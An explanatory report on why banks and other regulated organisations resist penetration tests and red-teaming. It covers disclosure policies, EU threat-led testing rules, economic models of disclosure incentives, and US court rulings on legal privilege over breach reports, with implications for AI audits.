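# Why regulated organisations resist adversarial testing, and what this implies for AI audits

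## What is adversarial testing, and how can an organisation resist it?

Adversarial testing means deliberately trying to make a system or an organisation fail in order to find its weaknesses. Banks, government departments and software companies use it on their computer networks, and AI companies use it on their models. A tester who succeeds brings the organisation bad news, which organisations have many ways of limiting. Some refuse the test or threaten the tester. Others agree to a test but set terms that allow it to find very little.

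Adversarial testing began in the military. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) recounts that the Prussian army adopted a tabletop war game in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used the same colours in simulations it ran for the US government, with red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency applied the idea to computers, using "red teams" to probe the security of classified systems.

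### The main terms

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system within an agreed scope, which sets out the systems the testers may touch and the methods they may use. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, a page on the penetration-testing entry in the US government's catalogue of security controls, lists time, resources and skills among the constraints on such a test, and criminals work under different constraints. A clean result therefore means that a particular team did not get in during a test of perhaps two weeks.

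A red team is a group that plays the attacker against an organisation or an AI system. The glossary entry *red team* from NIST, the US government's standards agency, limits the term to authorised people whose job is to show the defenders (the "blue team") what a successful attack would do and which defences work. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets rules for testing financial firms, distinguishes red teaming from conventional penetration testing by its breadth. A conventional penetration test looks for technical flaws, often in one system in isolation, while a red team test covers people, processes and technology together. A red team might well start by ringing the help desk and posing as an employee with a forgotten password, which someone testing a web server would not normally do.

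"Red-teaming" has a looser meaning in AI. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the common meaning as a group of testers repeatedly prompting a model, using different strategies, to draw out outputs that its developer doesn't want it to produce. People also use the term for simply measuring what a model can do, which is a different exercise. Majumdar and colleagues write in their working definition that developers typically collaborate in the testing. This fairly describes common practice, but it leaves out people who break a model without the developer's permission, who matter a good deal to the subject.

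A vulnerability disclosure policy is an organisation's published statement of how outsiders may report flaws and what it promises them. A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for such reports. Usage varies, however. *Cybersecurity*, a Congressional Research Service briefing on the US federal rules, says that a 2020 White House budget office memorandum puts open reporting, paid bounties and private penetration tests all under the heading of vulnerability disclosure. The three are worth separating because the organisation has a different degree of control over each.

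Coordinated disclosure means telling the owner of a flawed system first and publishing after an agreed time. Many people used to call this "responsible disclosure", and some still do. CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from a centre that mediates between people who find flaws and software makers, advises against the older name because the two sides disagree about what is irresponsible. Software makers object to publishing before a fix exists, and finders object to makers taking too long to fix the flaw.

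A safe harbour is a promise or a law that protects good-faith testers from lawsuits, prosecution or loss of access. Testers in the United States need one because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 prohibits outsiders from accessing computer systems without authorisation. In 2020, the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, ordered most executive-branch agencies to publish disclosure policies. The legal news site JD Supra noted that only a few agencies had by then formally exempted good-faith reporters from prosecution under the act.

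The protection that agencies now offer researchers has limits. Under CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template*, the agency promises not to "recommend or pursue legal action" over research that makes a good-faith effort to follow the policy. If a third party sues the researcher, the agency promises only to make known that it authorised the research. The order, as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, covers activities "that the agency concludes represent a good faith effort", so the agency whose flaws were reported also decides whether the researcher acted in good faith.

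### Passing an audit, failing a test

An audit checks whether an organisation meets stated criteria, while adversarial testing checks whether someone can make it fail. Security guidance has long treated these as separate jobs. Souppaya and Scarfone (2008), in a technical guide for NIST, list finding vulnerabilities and verifying compliance as different purposes of a security test. NIST's glossary entry *Information Security Testing*, taken from the same guide, covers only compliance. It defines testing as checking that controls work as the organisation's own security requirements specify, so such a test will not reveal weaknesses in the requirements themselves.

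A password can comply with a security rule and still be easy to crack. "Password-2026" satisfies a rule that requires at least twelve characters, including a capital letter, a digit and a symbol. An auditor can find that every password in a department follows this rule, and a tester can still get in the same afternoon with a cracking program, which tries common words and dates early on. Something similar happened at the US Department of the Interior. Its Office of Inspector General reported that staff passwords were easy to crack and that the department's complexity requirements were not enough to prevent unauthorised access, a weakness that checking compliance with those requirements could not reveal.

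The two exercises also differ in what a good result shows. An organisation can meet every criterion on a list, but, as CSET points out, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists and can never guarantee that none does. CSET adds that people often hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as an assurance that the model will be safe afterwards. The word "audit" has a similar problem in AI. An AI audit is an outside check of an AI system or company against stated criteria, and it may or may not include any attempt to make the system fail, so a company can truthfully announce an audit even if nobody has tried to attack its system.

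### Four routes to a test

How much an organisation can resist a test depends largely on who authorised it. The organisation may commission the test itself or openly invite outsiders to try. Testers may also come uninvited, or a regulator may require the test.

Suppose a large European bank lets customers download statements through a link that ends in an eight-digit number. A customer who logs in and changes one digit receives another customer's statement. Who learns of this flaw depends on how it is found.

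If the bank commissions a penetration test, its contract with the testing firm lists the systems in scope. If the statement service is listed, the testers will probably find the flaw and report it to the bank's head of security. The bank owns the report and decides whether the board, the regulator or the customers see it. If the service isn't listed, the testers won't examine it, and the bank will get a clean report even though the flaw is still there.

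When an organisation invites outsiders to report flaws, the person who finds a flaw knows about it before the organisation does. Suppose the bank copies its disclosure policy from the CISA template, and a curious customer changes one digit in the link and sees a stranger's name. Under the policy, she must stop there, notify the bank at once and show the data to nobody. She may report anonymously, but if she leaves contact details, the bank must acknowledge her report within three business days. The bank then asks for a reasonable amount of time to fix the problem before she publishes. She keeps a copy of her report, and once that time has passed, nothing in the policy forbids her to publish. A bug bounty can give the bank more control over publication if its terms make payment conditional on silence.

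Without the policy, the customer can still find the flaw, but in many countries looking at a stranger's statement may already count as unauthorised access. Neither she nor the bank has promised the other anything. She can write to the bank, a coordinator such as CERT/CC, the regulator or a newspaper, post the trick online, or keep quiet, so the bank may be the last to hear. CERT/CC observes that a website's operator can repair such a flaw in place, and that public disclosure is less common than for flaws in software that customers install themselves. If the customer doesn't publicise the flaw, the bank can fix the link overnight without anyone else finding out.

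The route through a regulator is the most elaborate. EU financial supervisors require threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate real attackers on a firm's live systems and the supervisor follows the test from start to finish. FMA's *DORA*, the Austrian supervisor's guidance on the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, gives three years as the expected interval between tests for firms that count as critical. Under the European Commission's regulation, the test of the bank would go roughly as follows.

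1. The authority notifies the bank that a test is due. The bank has three months to submit a project plan and six months to submit a document setting out the scope, which its own management body must approve first.
2. The bank chooses the testers and the functions they will attack. The authority checks both choices, and can stop the bank from hiring testers who do not qualify or withhold approval of a scope that would not make for an effective test.
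3. The testers attack for at least twelve weeks. The bank's defenders do not know. Only a small control team inside the bank, its management body, the authority, the testers and a firm that supplies intelligence about likely attackers may have information about the test.
4. The testers report progress every week to the control team and to the authority's test managers, so the authority could hear about the statement link within days.
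5. Within four weeks of the end of the attack the testers give the control team a written report, which the team must pass on to the defenders and the authority. The bank then writes a summary of the findings and a remediation plan, with a root cause for each one, and the authority issues an attestation.

The bank can no longer hide the flaw from its supervisor, but it still drafts the scope, picks the testers and writes the summary. The regulation also bars the testers from disclosing results without authorisation, and no step in the procedure gives the findings to customers. The compulsory test is therefore more secret than an uninvited one, so a customer is more likely to read about the flaw in the statement link if a stranger found it.

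### Which organisations are "regulated" or "incumbent"

In this report, a regulated organisation is one whose licence, reputation or legal position depends on appearing safe. This includes banks and hospitals, which are regulated in the ordinary sense, and also companies that need no licence but have made safety claims to customers, courts or governments and would suffer if those claims proved false.

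An incumbent is an established organisation that has a large share of its market or that others could not easily replace. Under the European Commission's regulation, authorities consider similar factors when deciding which firms must undergo a threat-led test, including a firm's size, its market share and how easily others could replace its services. A presumption in favour of testing covers systemically important banks, payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, and the trading venue with the largest national turnover in, for example, shares or bonds.

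Being regulated and being an incumbent often go together, but not always. A newly licensed payments start-up is regulated but not an incumbent. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are incumbents. They are also regulated, at least in the wider sense, because much of their standing depends on claims about safety. A deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or services, may be a hospital that could lose its licence or a shop with very little at stake.

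### Forms of resistance

Resistance can be open or quiet, and not every form is available on every route. Running from the most open to the quietest:

1. Refusing. The bank commissions no test, publishes no disclosure policy, or denies an evaluator access. Refusal does nothing against an uninvited tester, who never asked, and when a regulator has ordered the test it breaks the law.
2. Threatening. The bank warns the customer who found the statement link that it will sue her, report her to the police or close her account. Uninvited testers are the most exposed to this, but an invited one who strays outside the policy loses her protection too.
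3. Narrowing the scope. The bank permits a test of its home page and leaves out the statement service, or forbids the methods most likely to work. Some limits are plainly sensible. The CISA template rules out flooding a system with traffic, which would hurt its users, and agencies may not authorise tests on a supplier's systems without the supplier's consent. It also rules out phishing, a favourite method of real attackers. An outsider will often find it hard to tell a prudent exclusion from a convenient one, which is presumably why CISA told agencies to bring all their internet-accessible systems into scope within two years.
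4. Delaying. The bank postpones the start, or keeps asking the finder for more time before she publishes. The template's "reasonable amount of time" comes with no number attached.
5. Controlling publication. The bank lets the test go ahead and binds the testers to silence, or publishes a summary of its own in which the statement link does not appear.
6. Accepting the report without acting on it. The bank thanks the testers, files their findings and leaves the link as it was. Majumdar and colleagues warn that red teaming becomes a "performative exercise" when no process turns findings into repairs. This is the hardest form to prove, since inaction looks much like slow work. The public record of the Department of the Interior OIG password inspection, for instance, lists two recommendations as open, and the listing alone cannot show whether anyone was resisting them.

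Gutiérrez-Rincón's *Beyond the internal dynamics of organizational responses to conflicting institutional demands* (2014) summarises a more general scheme, in which Christine Oliver (1991) sorted organisations' responses to outside demands into five types: acquiescence, compromise, avoidance, defiance and manipulation. Refusals and threats are defiance. Bargaining over scope and dates is compromise, and filing a report without acting on it is avoidance that looks like acquiescence. Manipulation, the attempt to change the demand itself, is not in the list above because it happens earlier, when a company lobbies over what a testing law will require.

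Oliver also expected organisations' responses to depend on the legal coercion behind a demand. They would defy the demand where coercion is weak, compromise or avoid it where coercion is moderate, and comply where it is strong. The bank would then threaten a stranger who finds the statement link, and haggle over scope with a supervisor that has limited powers. These are hypotheses about organisations in general, and they do not predict whether a bank that complies with a strong regulator would also repair the link.

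## Why would an organisation prefer not to be tested?

An organisation can lose money by learning of a flaw that is cheap to repair. The bank with the faulty statement link might fix it in an afternoon, then spend a year answering its supervisor's questions about how long the link had been open and who had used it. A bank that expects this has a reason not to look for flaws, even if nobody there is careless or dishonest.

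A simple model with illustrative figures shows when that reason is strong enough for an organisation to prefer not to be tested. In the model, one organisation decides whether to pay for one test of one system.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| q | chance that the system has a serious flaw | 0.3 |
| h | chance that someone exploits the flaw if it stays | 0.1 |
| L | the organisation's own loss if that happens | $20m |
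| E | the loss to others, such as customers | $60m |
| R | cost of repair | $0.5m |
| K | cost of knowing | $2m |
| c | price of the test | $0.1m |

The cost of knowing, K, is what an organisation loses because it or others have learned of a flaw, not counting the cost of repair. Assume for now that the test finds any flaw that exists, and that the repair always removes it. Assume also that K is a transfer, so someone else gains whatever the organisation loses. If the organisation is a bank, for instance, its fines go to the treasury and the customers who leave take their business to another bank.

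If the organisation tests, it pays c. With probability q the testers find a flaw, and the organisation then pays R and K but escapes an expected loss of hL. Its gain from testing is

q(hL − R − K) − c

With these figures, an unrepaired flaw costs the organisation $2m on average (a 10% chance of losing $20m), while finding and repairing it costs $2.5m. Each discovery leaves the organisation $0.5m worse off. The test costs $0.1m and has a 30% chance of finding a flaw, so the organisation loses $0.25m on average by testing.

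Society's gain leaves out K, which is only a transfer, and includes the losses of customers:

q(h(L + E) − R) − c

This comes to $2.15m, so the organisation would turn down a test that is well worth having. If K were zero, the organisation would gain $0.35m from the test and would agree to it, even while ignoring its customers' losses. With the other figures unchanged, it would refuse the test once K passed about $1.17m.

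In practice, part of K is a cost to society rather than a transfer, because lawyers and compliance staff spend time on the aftermath. But even if all of K were such a cost, society would still gain $1.55m from the test.

More importantly, real tests miss things. If the test finds an existing flaw with probability d, the organisation's gain becomes qd(hL − R − K) − c. The part in brackets is negative here, so the organisation loses less when the test is less likely to find the flaw. A test that is certain to find nothing costs it only the $0.1m fee, against $0.25m for a thorough one, but society gets no benefit for that money. An organisation that can't refuse a test therefore has a reason to arrange a weak one, perhaps by narrowing its scope.

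### What makes knowledge expensive

An organisation can avoid some reporting duties by not testing, because those duties begin only when it learns something. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives the example of a US Food and Drug Administration requirement that companies investigating a new drug report any finding from animal tests that suggests a significant risk to people.

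A licence can raise K further. A supervisor who learns of a serious flaw may demand new controls, hold up the bank's plans to expand, or ask whether its managers are fit to run it. An unlicensed shop with the same flaw on its website might pay the same amount for the repair, R, and perhaps very little else.

Then there is the courtroom. A company that knew of a danger and did nothing is in a worse position than one that didn't know, and Polinsky and Shavell point to lawsuits over drugs, medical devices, cars and tobacco in which failure to disclose was an issue. (A company may try to reduce this part of K by having its lawyers commission the test, in the hope that legal privilege will keep the report out of evidence.)

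Punishing organisations for ignoring known flaws encourages them to repair the flaws they find, but it can also give them a reason not to look. Suppose the repair costs $3m instead of $0.5m. The organisation would rather leave the flaw alone, since the flaw costs it only $2m on average, though it costs society $8m. Now suppose a court would add $15m to the organisation's loss if it had known about the flaw and done nothing. Ignoring a known flaw then costs $3.5m on average, so the organisation repairs it. But an organisation that foresees this would rather not find the flaw, because finding it would mean spending $3m to avoid an average loss of $2m.

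### Why silence does not give the organisation away

The model assumes that a bank faces no penalty for avoiding tests. But customers and supervisors might notice the avoidance, assume the worst and punish the bank for it. Economists have worked out when this happens.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller whose boxes each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and can't lie, but may say as little as he likes. If he says nothing, a buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because if it held three apples he could have said "at least three" and charged more. If he says "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six. Buyers always assume the worst that fits what the seller has said, so he does best to tell them everything. Economists call this unravelling,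 because the best sellers disclose first, which makes those still silent look worse, so the next best disclose too, and so on down to the last.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches a similar result for "persuasion games", in which an interested party chooses what data to show a decision-maker. One of its examples is a regulated firm facing its regulator. If communication costs nothing and the regulator can detect any withholding, the regulator should treat gaps with "extreme skepticism", and the firm's best response is to disclose everything. On this argument, the bank would reveal its test results without a law requiring it to.

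But Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, whereas a bank's customers usually don't know whether it has tested the statement service. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers withhold news that would move the share price without changing future earnings. Smith's Stanford lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, set out a version in which a manager may have no news and cannot prove it, so a manager who withholds bad news can be mistaken for one who has no news.

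To see how much cover this gives, suppose that 100 banks each have a 30% chance of a serious flaw, and that customers choose a bank before any of them has made repairs.

- If all 100 have tested and everyone knows it, 70 publish clean results and 30 stay silent. Silence proves that a bank has a flaw.
- If 50 have tested, 35 publish clean results. The 65 silent banks are the 15 that found flaws and the 50 that never looked, of which another 15 have flaws. A silent bank has a flaw with probability 30/65, or 46%.
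- If only ten have tested, seven publish. Of the 93 silent banks, 30 have flaws, which is 32%.

When few banks test, silence does a bank almost no harm. A customer who hears nothing raises their estimate of the chance of a flaw only from 30% to 32%. Banks that never tested suffer a little from this suspicion and would like to prove that they didn't test, but that is very hard to do. Polinsky and Shavell assume that an auditor could not certify that a firm lacks information, although a state with subpoenas and sworn testimony might establish that a firm has some.

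Outsiders' ignorance helps the bank in other ways too. In some of the models that *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) reviews, the sender can reveal any part of its evidence and pretend that the rest doesn't exist. A bank that has run five tests could publish only the three clean ones. Customers also can't be suspicious of silence about a danger they haven't thought of. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) found, in a model of a single seller, that disclosure becomes less likely as the share of customers unaware of a possible harm grows.

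Smith notes, however, that managers often announce bad news, and cites an analysis by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma (2020) in which the standard models could not explain how often managers issue gloomy earnings forecasts. Managers may want a reputation for candour, or fear lawsuits if they delay. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) offers another explanation, that uncertainty about the cost of disclosure can itself lead firms to reveal bad news. But earnings are a poor guide to security flaws, because everyone knows that managers have some information about earnings, and the true figure will come out within months. In the example above, a flaw that nobody looks for has a 90% chance of never hurting anyone, so the bank may well never have to explain it.

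### A duty to disclose what one finds

Requiring organisations to publish what they find, though an obvious remedy, makes it less attractive to look, because the duty applies only to organisations that have found something.

Polinsky and Shavell built a model of this. Each firm can pay to learn how much harm its product does, and some firms can find out more cheaply than others. Suppose a firm would earn $25m if customers knew its product was harmless, $9m if they knew it was dangerous, and $16m if they knew only that the two were equally likely. (These are invented figures that fit their formulas for a linear demand curve.)

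If the law requires disclosure, a firm that investigates earns either $25m or $9m, an average of $17m. This is $1m more than it would earn by staying ignorant, so it will spend up to $1m on investigating.

If disclosure is voluntary, a firm with bad news keeps quiet. Suppose half of all firms have investigated. Customers are then somewhat suspicious of silent firms, each of which earns about $13.4m. A firm that investigates earns $25m if the news is good and $13.4m if it is bad, an average of $19.2m. Investigating therefore adds $5.8m to its average earnings, before the cost of the investigation, partly because the firm can hide bad news and partly because firms that don't investigate now earn less. A firm whose investigation would cost $3m will go ahead only if it is allowed to keep the result private.

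Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. When disclosure is mandatory, customers learn everything that firms know. When it is voluntary, more firms investigate and those with good results publish them, so customers may learn more about safe products and less about dangerous ones. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition for when one effect outweighs the other.

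Some of this literature supports disclosure duties. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, also finds that people investigate more when they may keep quiet, but concludes that they investigate too much and that a duty to disclose is desirable for sellers. For example, on Polinsky and Shavell's formulas, the information in the figures above is worth $2m to society, but a firm that may hide bad news would spend up to $5.8m to get it. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* qualifies the 1994 result. If owners know more than buyers even before they investigate, a duty to disclose no longer brings about the ideal outcome. Banks are probably in this position, since their engineers tend to have a fair idea of which systems are fragile.

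None of this quite fits adversarial testing, because the firms in Polinsky and Shavell's model decide how carefully to make the product before they learn how harmful it is. What they learn can change the price and the number of buyers, but not the product. People test computer systems mainly to repair them. Repair gives the organisation an extra reason to test, worth hL − R for each flaw found. It also means society loses more when the organisation doesn't test, because flaws stay unrepaired.

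Liability for customers' losses could change the decision. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. If the organisation in the first example had to cover its customers' $60m loss as well as its own $20m, it would gain $1.55m by testing, even with K at $2m. Polinsky and Shavell find that under strict liability it makes no difference whether disclosure is compulsory, because fully compensated customers don't need to know the risk. But full compensation is doubtful when data leaks. A customer whose identity is stolen three years later may be unable to show which company lost her details.

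Negligence rules are less effective at encouraging firms to investigate. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms take exactly the care that courts require and so never pay damages, which leaves them with the same incentive to investigate as if there were no liability.

It may help more to let outsiders see that a test has taken place. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) reports a result by Gentzkow and Kamenica that disclosure rules make no difference to the outcome when outsiders can see the sender gathering evidence and every sender can prove its true position. Grossman's reasoning applies again. If everyone knows that the bank hired testers in March, and it has published nothing by September, customers can infer that the results were bad. Secrecy does not always reduce research, however. The same paper describes work by Henry (2009) in which a sender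 may do extra research in private to offset the suspicion that it reports only good results.

Raising the penalty for withholding information may make organisations disclose less. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who owes damages if caught withholding an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often as the damages or the chance of being caught increases. A plausible reason is that buyers will pay more for an asset sold without disclosure if they expect compensation when it disappoints them.

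A government could also require firms to investigate their products. Polinsky and Shavell say that making firms disclose everything they find would be desirable if regulators could perfectly control what firms investigate, but regulators don't know enough to do that. At the time of their paper, US rules required bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and did not require them to test how long brake cables last. Mattress makers had to test for fire resistance over 30 minutes, but not for whether the smoke was toxic.

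### Who inside the organisation pays

A particular manager approves the test, although this section has so far treated the organisation as a single decision-maker. She and her employer bear the drawbacks of testing in different proportions.

Suppose the 10% chance of an attack is spread evenly over the five years before the bank replaces the statement service, and the manager responsible expects to change jobs in one year. The chance of an attack before she leaves is 2%, and the bank's expected loss in that time is $0.4m. Her successor will face most of the risk but has no say in whether the bank repairs the flaw now. The repair would cost $0.5m out of this year's budget, so if the manager cares only about results during her own tenure, she won't want it even if K is zero. If a test found the flaw, people would also ask why her department built the service that way.

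*Reforms as Experiments* (Campbell, 1969) describes much the same problem in government. Campbell, a psychologist, wanted officials to try out social programmes, measure the results, and drop the ones that failed. He observed that officials usually win support for a reform by promising that it will work. After that, an honest evaluation can only confirm what they said or embarrass them, and most of them sensibly prefer evaluations whose results they can control. "There is safety under the cloak of ignorance," he wrote. He added that the facts needed to judge a programme can also be used to judge the honesty and efficiency of the people running it.

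Campbell gave mock advice to "trapped administrators", his term for officials who cannot risk failure. He told them to collect testimonials from grateful clients, preferably signed and handed directly to the person who provided the service. He also told them to compare people who finished a training course with people who dropped out, so that the more determined trainees would make the course look good. A bank might do the equivalent by testing its newest system, built by its best team, and publishing the result as evidence about the bank's security in general.

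Campbell's remedy was for officials to change what they promise. An official who says "this is a serious problem, and if policy A fails we will try policy B" can survive the failure of policy A. The same applies to organisations that make claims about safety. A bank that has told customers its systems are secure has a larger K than one that has told them it finds and fixes several serious flaws a year, because the second bank can announce another flaw without contradicting itself. Campbell also wanted evaluators to judge policies rather than individual administrators, because he expected threatened administrators to sabotage the measurements.

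Campbell's evidence for this was thin. He relied on what he called recurrent anecdotes of officials trying to suppress unwelcome findings. He also gave counterexamples, such as the US government's publication of unemployment and cost-of-living figures that embarrassed the administrations in office. His account fits best where the person who made the promise can also choose the test.

Organisations also resist testing for a reason that has little to do with blame, which is that their daily work depends on treating some questions as settled. A bank can process millions of payments a day because its staff don't ask each morning whether the payment system is sound, and other departments rely on it being sound. An evaluator reopens such questions. If she finds a serious flaw, the people who must change their routines are often not the people who wanted the test, so a chief executive may favour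 testing in general while each department finds good reasons to postpone its own.

### Reasons that have nothing to do with exposure

Organisations that decline a test seldom say they fear the result. They are more likely to say that testing could interrupt the service, expose customers' data or teach criminals how to attack. They may also say that it produces false alarms, or that they don't have the staff. Any of these reasons can be true.

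The risk of an outage makes a test more expensive. A 2% chance of a $5m outage adds $0.1m to c. If K were zero, the organisation would still gain $0.25m and should test. The chance of an outage would have to reach 7% before it had reason to refuse, and at that point society would still gain $1.8m from the test. An organisation can therefore honestly refuse a worthwhile test because it counts the cost of its own outage but not its customers' losses, so a refusal alone doesn't show that it has something to hide. But EU supervisors already require tests on the live systems of critical financial firms, so a large bank can hardly claim that live testing is always too dangerous. A hospital with old equipment attached to patients has a much better case for refusing live tests.

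Customers' data is a real concern, as the statement link shows, but the bank can often protect it easily by opening two dummy accounts and asking the tester to try to get into one from the other. This won't catch a flaw that affects only real records, such as accounts the bank inherited in a merger.

Publishing an attack method raises h for everyone who hasn't yet made the repair. This objection is weak for a website that the operator can fix overnight, but strong for a pacemaker or a car. The risk also gives honest organisations a reason to keep quiet. As *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) notes in its summary of earlier theory, unravelling is incomplete if disclosure is costly. Outsiders therefore can't assume the worst about every organisation that stays silent. But the objection applies only to publishing, so it doesn't justify refusing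 a confidential test.

False alarms cost money. If an open invitation brings in 200 worthless reports, and each takes $500 of an engineer's time, the organisation spends $0.1m, as much as the test in the example. If suspicion alone triggers a duty to report, the organisation may also pay part of K for a flaw that doesn't exist. The organisation can reduce bad reports by asking for a working demonstration.

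Lack of staff is perhaps the best of these objections. If nobody is available to make repairs, the organisation pays for the test and takes on the burden of knowing about the flaw, but the flaw remains. Society also gains little, unless customers can protect themselves. An organisation in this position should be able to show a list of known flaws waiting for repair, and should prefer a smaller or later test to none.

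Offering to remove the stated obstacle can help distinguish legitimate objections from fear of exposure. The offer might be to test a copy of the system, use dummy accounts, delay publication for a year, or pay for the extra engineers. An organisation worried about outages should accept a test on a copy. If it raises a new objection to each offer, fear of exposure becomes the more likely explanation, though a second objection alone proves little, since an organisation can have two honest reasons.

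An organisation's private testing can also indicate why it resists independent testing. Suppose a bank pays a firm to attack its live payment system under a confidentiality clause, but says the same attack by an independent tester would be too dangerous. If the two testers are equally skilled, the risk of an outage is much the same, and the main difference is who learns the result.

The best evidence would come from a change in K that left the other costs alone, such as a new law keeping test reports out of court. Testing should then increase if organisations had been avoiding it for fear of lawsuits, but not if they had been avoiding it because of outages.

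This comparison could mislead, as an example in Campbell's paper shows. Connecticut cracked down on speeding after a record number of road deaths in 1955. Deaths fell from 324 to 284 the next year, and the governor credited the crackdown with saving 40 lives. Campbell showed that the number had often changed by similar amounts before, and that a fall was likely after such a bad year, although he concluded that the crackdown had done some good. Laws about security testing may well follow scandals too, when frightened organisations would probably have tested more even without a law. A fair comparison would need figures for several years both before and after the law, and for similar organisations that it did not cover.

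## How does fear of lawsuits change what gets tested and written down?

American courts already keep some security reports out of evidence. A company is more likely to be able to protect a report if it commissions the work after a break-in than before one, so comparing the two situations gives a rough idea of how much the fear of lawsuits matters.

Suppose that criminals use the faulty statement link to copy thousands of bank statements, and the customers sue. At the stage of an American lawsuit called discovery, the customers' lawyers can demand documents that bear on the case, including the bank's security reports. Legal privilege gives the bank two possible grounds for withholding one:

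- Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between lawyer and client for the purpose of legal advice. It can extend to an expert who helps the lawyer understand the client's information, such as an accountant who explains the client's books. It doesn't cover advice that the client really wanted from the expert.
- Work-product protection covers documents that a company, its lawyers or their consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit. A court can override it if the other side shows enough need for the document.

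Neither ground protects the underlying facts. The bank can't keep its server logs from the customers by sending them to a lawyer.

An investigation into a break-in is a difficult case because the bank's engineers need to know how the criminals got in so they can fix the link, and its lawyers need the same information to defend the bank. To decide whether work-product protection applies, courts generally ask whether the bank would have commissioned much the same report if a lawsuit had been unlikely, and the bank has to prove that it would not have. Judges look at who hired the security firm and when, what the contract covered, who paid, who received the report, and whether it recommends repairs.

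### Two reports that courts ordered companies to hand over

In 2019 Capital One, an American bank, discovered that someone had stolen the personal data of about 100 million customers. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant, a security firm, to investigate such incidents and report on them. It hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and four days later the three signed a new agreement. Mandiant would provide the same services, but the lawyers would direct the work and receive the report. Mandiant delivered the report in September, and it then went to the bank's board, about 50 employees, four regulators and the bank's accountant.

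Customers suing Capital One asked for Mandiant's report, and in June 2020 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, in *In re Capital One*, ordered the bank to hand it over. The court accepted that lawsuits were likely when Mandiant began work, but Capital One had not shown that the report would have been different without the prospect of lawsuits. The old and new contracts described the same services. The bank had paid Mandiant's retainer as a "business critical" expense. When the retainer ran out, the bank paid from its cybersecurity budget and later relabelled those payments as legal expenses. The court also took the report's wide distribution as a sign that the bank needed it for business reasons.

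Capital One objected that this would be "unworkable", arguing that companies would either stop keeping an investigator on retainer or call in one they had not worked with before in the middle of an attack. The court answered that companies could use different vendors, contracts or teams for the two kinds of work.

Clark Hill, a law firm, had used different vendors, and it lost too. Hackers attacked the firm in September 2017, and one of its clients, Guo Wengui, sued after confidential information about him became public. Clark Hill said there had been two investigations, one by its usual security company, eSentire, to get the business running again, and one by Duff & Phelps, which its outside lawyers had hired purely to help them give legal advice. Clark Hill disclosed eSentire's documents and withheld the Duff & Phelps report. A federal court in Minnesota had accepted a similar arrangement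 in 2015, after a breach at the retailer Target.

Boasberg (2021), in *Wengui v. Clark Hill PLC et al*, rejected this account after reading the report in private. The judge found no sign that eSentire had investigated after the day Duff & Phelps arrived, two days into the attack. Clark Hill had also told the plaintiff that it understood the attack solely through its outside lawyers and their consultants, which was hard to reconcile with the claim that eSentire had investigated separately. Clark Hill had shared the report with IT staff and the FBI, and the report contained pages of advice on improving security. Boasberg concluded that Clark Hill's real aim was to obtain Duff & Phelps's expertise in cybersecurity.

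Both companies lost protection partly because they had used their reports sensibly. Engineers need to see a report to fix the flaws it describes, and most companies that have just had a break-in want advice on preventing another. A lawyer who wants to keep the next report out of court therefore has a reason to limit who sees it and leave out that advice, which makes it less useful.

### What lawyers tell investigators

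Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, describe the first empirical study of whether lawyers do this. They held 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes between 2020 and 2022. They spoke to 23 lawyers who handle breaches, and to insurers, regulators and forensic investigators, who work out how an attacker got in.

The biggest effect was on the final report. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write one, and about half normally told them not to. One lawyer recalled getting written reports in about 75% of cases before the Capital One ruling and in at most 25% afterwards. An investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

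When investigators did write a report, lawyers edited it. One lawyer's instruction was "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator remembered spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who didn't want a particular server called "vulnerable".

Several lawyers particularly disliked written recommendations. One explained that if the investigators list nine improvements and the client makes only three, the next set of plaintiffs will ask about the other six. Many lawyers thought spoken advice was enough. Investigators disagreed, since the employee who hears the advice may leave before acting on it, and nobody can usefully read out 7,000 internet addresses that a company needs to block. Without written recommendations, an IT manager who wants money for repairs also has no such document to show the board.

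Most lawyers restricted the important discussions to a small group of decision-makers. Engineers who knew the systems best joined a call, answered questions and then had to leave. Insurers almost never received anything in writing, even though they often paid for much of the investigation. One insurance broker described lawyers who presented slides but wouldn't let insurers take photos.

Regulators with more power had more success. One lawyer always complied with requests from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which the client also dealt with on other matters, but many thought it wasn't worth complying with the Federal Trade Commission. A state insurance regulator could usually get information from insurers that had suffered breaches, because it could threaten their licences. This roughly fits Oliver's scheme, which predicts that organisations comply when coercion is strong and turn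 to avoidance when it is weaker.

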